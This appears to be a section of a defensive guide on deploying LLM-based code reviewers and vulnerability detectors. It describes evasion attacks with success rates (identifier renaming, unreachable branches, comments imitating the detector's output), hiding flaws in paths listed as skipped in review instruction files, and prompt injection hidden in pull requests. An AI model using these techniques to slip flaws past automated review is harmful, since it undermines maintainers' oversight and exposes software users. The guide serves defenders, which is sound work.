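Since September 2026, a repository can let Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals it requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. If a repository requires only one approval and has no other rule, turning the feature on could let a change through without human approval. A team that wants Copilot's approval to count should therefore also require one from a person.

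Customers can also turn an advisory tool into a gate. Anthropic's Code Review always ends with a neutral result, but it publishes a count of serious findings that a customer's own software can use to block a merge. A review that fails or times out is also marked neutral and has no findings. If the gate treated missing findings as a clean result, it would let through any change that makes the review fail, so it should hold those changes for a person to review.

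#### Why better defences don't settle the matter

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, co-written by Alina Oprea, one of Sun's co-authors. It lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main mitigations for evasion, and describes the limits of each. For example, adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean data, and formal verification is hard to scale to large models.

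Sun and colleagues' tests of two defenses fit that assessment. Neither adversarial training nor voting over randomly renamed copies of the code, a form of smoothing, came close to stopping their attacks. Both may still be worth using if they make evasion harder without causing the detector to miss too many vulnerabilities in undisguised code. But a detector that approves code on its own must withstand the most determined user trying to evade it, and none of the hardened detectors has been shown to do that.

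### Who may query the detector

Keeping a model's weights secret can help greatly against one kind of attack but very little against others. Sun and colleagues found both results with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which flagged 1,121 of their 5,000 vulnerable functions before the attacks. The attacks without access to the model's gradients used text prepared on a smaller model.

| Attack on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Success rate | Detections hidden, out of 1,121 |
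|---|---|---|
| Renaming, without the target's gradients | 26.94% | 302 |
| Renaming, with the target's gradients | 92.60% | 1,038 |
| Unreachable branch, without the target's gradients | 63.15% | 708 |
| Best of five positions, without the target's gradients | 99.38% | 1,114 |

Denying the attacker access to the gradients kept renaming from hiding 736 of the 1,121 detections. But an attacker who could also use comments, preprocessor text and unreachable branches hid all but seven, even without the gradients. If comments and preprocessor text were stripped, unreachable branches alone would still hide 63% of the detections.

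The benefit also depends on the attacker's substitute model. When Sun and colleagues prepared the renaming attack on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, it succeeded only 6% to 7% of the time, compared with 26.94% when they prepared it on a 14-billion-parameter model. Attackers with better substitutes may do better. Qwen's weights are public, so in practice only the computing time keeps attackers from using its gradients. A defender who wants secrecy needs a model with private weights, and even then some attacks need no preparation on any model. Across Sun and colleagues' targets, random renaming succeeded 7% to 30% of the time, and comments imitating the detector's own output format succeeded 55% to 99% of the time.

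#### Limits on queries and explanations

The price of each query can limit an attacker's search as effectively as a formal cap. Anthropic says its code reviews average $15 to $25 and 20 minutes each. The roughly 1,500 queries per function that Duan and colleagues' attack needed against CodeBERT would then cost $22,500 to $37,500 and take 500 hours if run one after another. But if the tool reviews every push from an outside contributor, the project pays for the attacker's queries. Reviewing only once, or only when a maintainer asks, would limit both the project's bill and the feedback the attacker gets.

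These limits don't stop an attacker from practising elsewhere. Anthropic also offers a command that reviews changes on the user's own computer, where a project's maintainers can't see or count the attempts. The local review may not give the same results as the hosted one, but an attacker could use it as a substitute. A team that uses a publicly sold detector should assume that attackers can buy it too and test their code before submitting it.

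Anthropic's tool also attaches each finding to a line of code and explains why the model flagged it, which helps both honest and hostile authors. One compromise is to give explanations to trusted developers immediately and have a maintainer pass them on to outside contributors, though honest outsiders would then wait longer for help.

A project's review instructions can also help an attacker. With Anthropic's review tool, a repository can include a `REVIEW.md` file that lists paths where the tool should report nothing, such as generated code or bundled copies of other projects. In a public repository, a hostile author can read that list and put the flaw in one of those paths. Maintainers should make sure another check covers every path the detector skips, and that a pull request can't change the instructions used to review it.

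#### Hostile instructions to the reviewer

Attackers can also use code to manipulate the tool that reviews it. Microsoft (2026) warns that AI reviewers for pull requests combine text from untrusted users with their own instructions, and that other software may then act on the output. Some of these tools can also change files and create commits, so an instruction hidden in a pull request could cause unwanted changes to the code as well as hide a flaw.

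The documentation for Anthropic's *claude-code-security-review*, an automated reviewer for GitHub, says the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before the tool runs on any outside contribution. The tool therefore can't be the first barrier against hostile contributors, because a person has to look at their code before the tool does.

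Restricting a review tool's permissions limits the harm if an attack succeeds. The tool needs to read code and post comments, but it doesn't need to merge changes or publish releases. If it runs the submitted code to confirm a flaw, it should use an isolated environment without passwords or access to other systems.

### What a "safe" verdict permits

A "safe" verdict is useful evidence when nobody has rewritten the code to evade the detector. The example detector passes 19.2% of vulnerable functions and 91.6% of safe ones, so a "safe" verdict multiplies the odds of a vulnerability by 0.192/0.916, or 0.21. If one function in 100 is vulnerable, about one in 470 of those that pass is vulnerable.

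If an author submits a vulnerable function only after the detector has passed it, the same calculation gives 1/0.916, or 1.09, because all of that author's vulnerable functions pass while 8.4% of ordinary safe functions do not. A "safe" verdict therefore makes a flaw very slightly more likely, and in practice gives the reviewer no reassurance.

A policy can reflect this difference by basing what the verdict permits on who wrote the code and what the code does:

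| Change | What a "safe" verdict may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine code from a trusted developer | Lower its priority for a detailed security review | Replace tests or human approval |
| Code from a trusted developer that handles passwords, permissions or outside data | Help the reviewer decide where to start | Lower its priority |
| Any code from an outside contributor | Nothing | Shorten or cancel any other check |

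Trust in the developer is only a rough guide, since an attacker may steal a trusted developer's account or spend months earning that trust. Sensitive code therefore gets a full review regardless of its author. An alarm is worth checking even when a stranger wrote the code, because a hostile author gains nothing by leaving a real flaw in a form that the detector flags.

### Which other checks remain

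The other checks should run whatever the detector reports. They are most useful when they rely on something the detector doesn't. Static analysis applies fixed rules to the program's structure, fuzzing runs the program without reading its source text, and tests check behaviour the developers have specified. A second language model may add less than any of these if the two models tend to miss the same vulnerabilities.

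An AI security tool does not necessarily include those checks. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex Security relies on neither fuzzing nor signature-based scanning. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) adds that the tool does not start from a static analyser's results, because the hardest flaws often involve a security check that is present but doesn't guarantee what the system needs. That is an argument for having a model look for such flaws, but a team that also wants static analysis has to run it separately.

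None of these checks is enough alone. The static analyser Checkmarx missed more than half of the vulnerable code in the ZigZag tests, and a fuzzer may never reach the faulty line. Hostile authors can also test their code against public analysers and fuzzers before submitting it. They can't so easily prepare for private tests, or for a reviewer who asks why the change needs a particular piece of code. Sun and colleagues excluded human review and combinations with conventional analysis from their experiments, so their success rates apply only to a detector working alone.

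Coding style checks can help with the cruder attacks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their optimised text often looks unnatural and that a project's naming rules might catch it. Those rules would do little against the ordinary refactorings that misled agents in Zhu and colleagues' study, because such refactorings resemble normal development work.

### When to test again

A robustness result applies to one version of the model, with its prompt, threshold, cleaning steps and tools. If any of these change, the detector needs a new test. The supplier may make such changes itself. Anthropic, for instance, tunes its reviewer using developers' ratings of the reviewer's findings. Customers should ask how they will be told about updates, and regularly run a small fixed test to help catch unannounced ones.

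With 200 vulnerable functions and a recall of about 81%, that test has a 95% margin of error of roughly 5.5 points, so it could miss a small decline. The team can learn more by running the old and new versions of the detector on the same functions and inspecting each detection that disappeared. The test should also include patched versions of these functions, to catch an update that simply flags more code.

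The team should retest the detector after changing it, but also when researchers publish a new class of attack, when the project starts accepting code from strangers, or when someone finds a flaw that passed review. In that last case, the team should check whether the detector misses the flaw in its original form or only after a rewrite. If it misses both forms, the detector may need better training data. If it misses only the rewritten form, the team should include that rewrite in every later test.

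Each of these occasions requires a new attack as well as a replay of old examples. If testers attack 100 flagged functions and every attempt fails, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. This figure applies only to the attack they tried and to functions like those they tested, so even a perfect result does not justify letting the detector approve code from unknown contributors.
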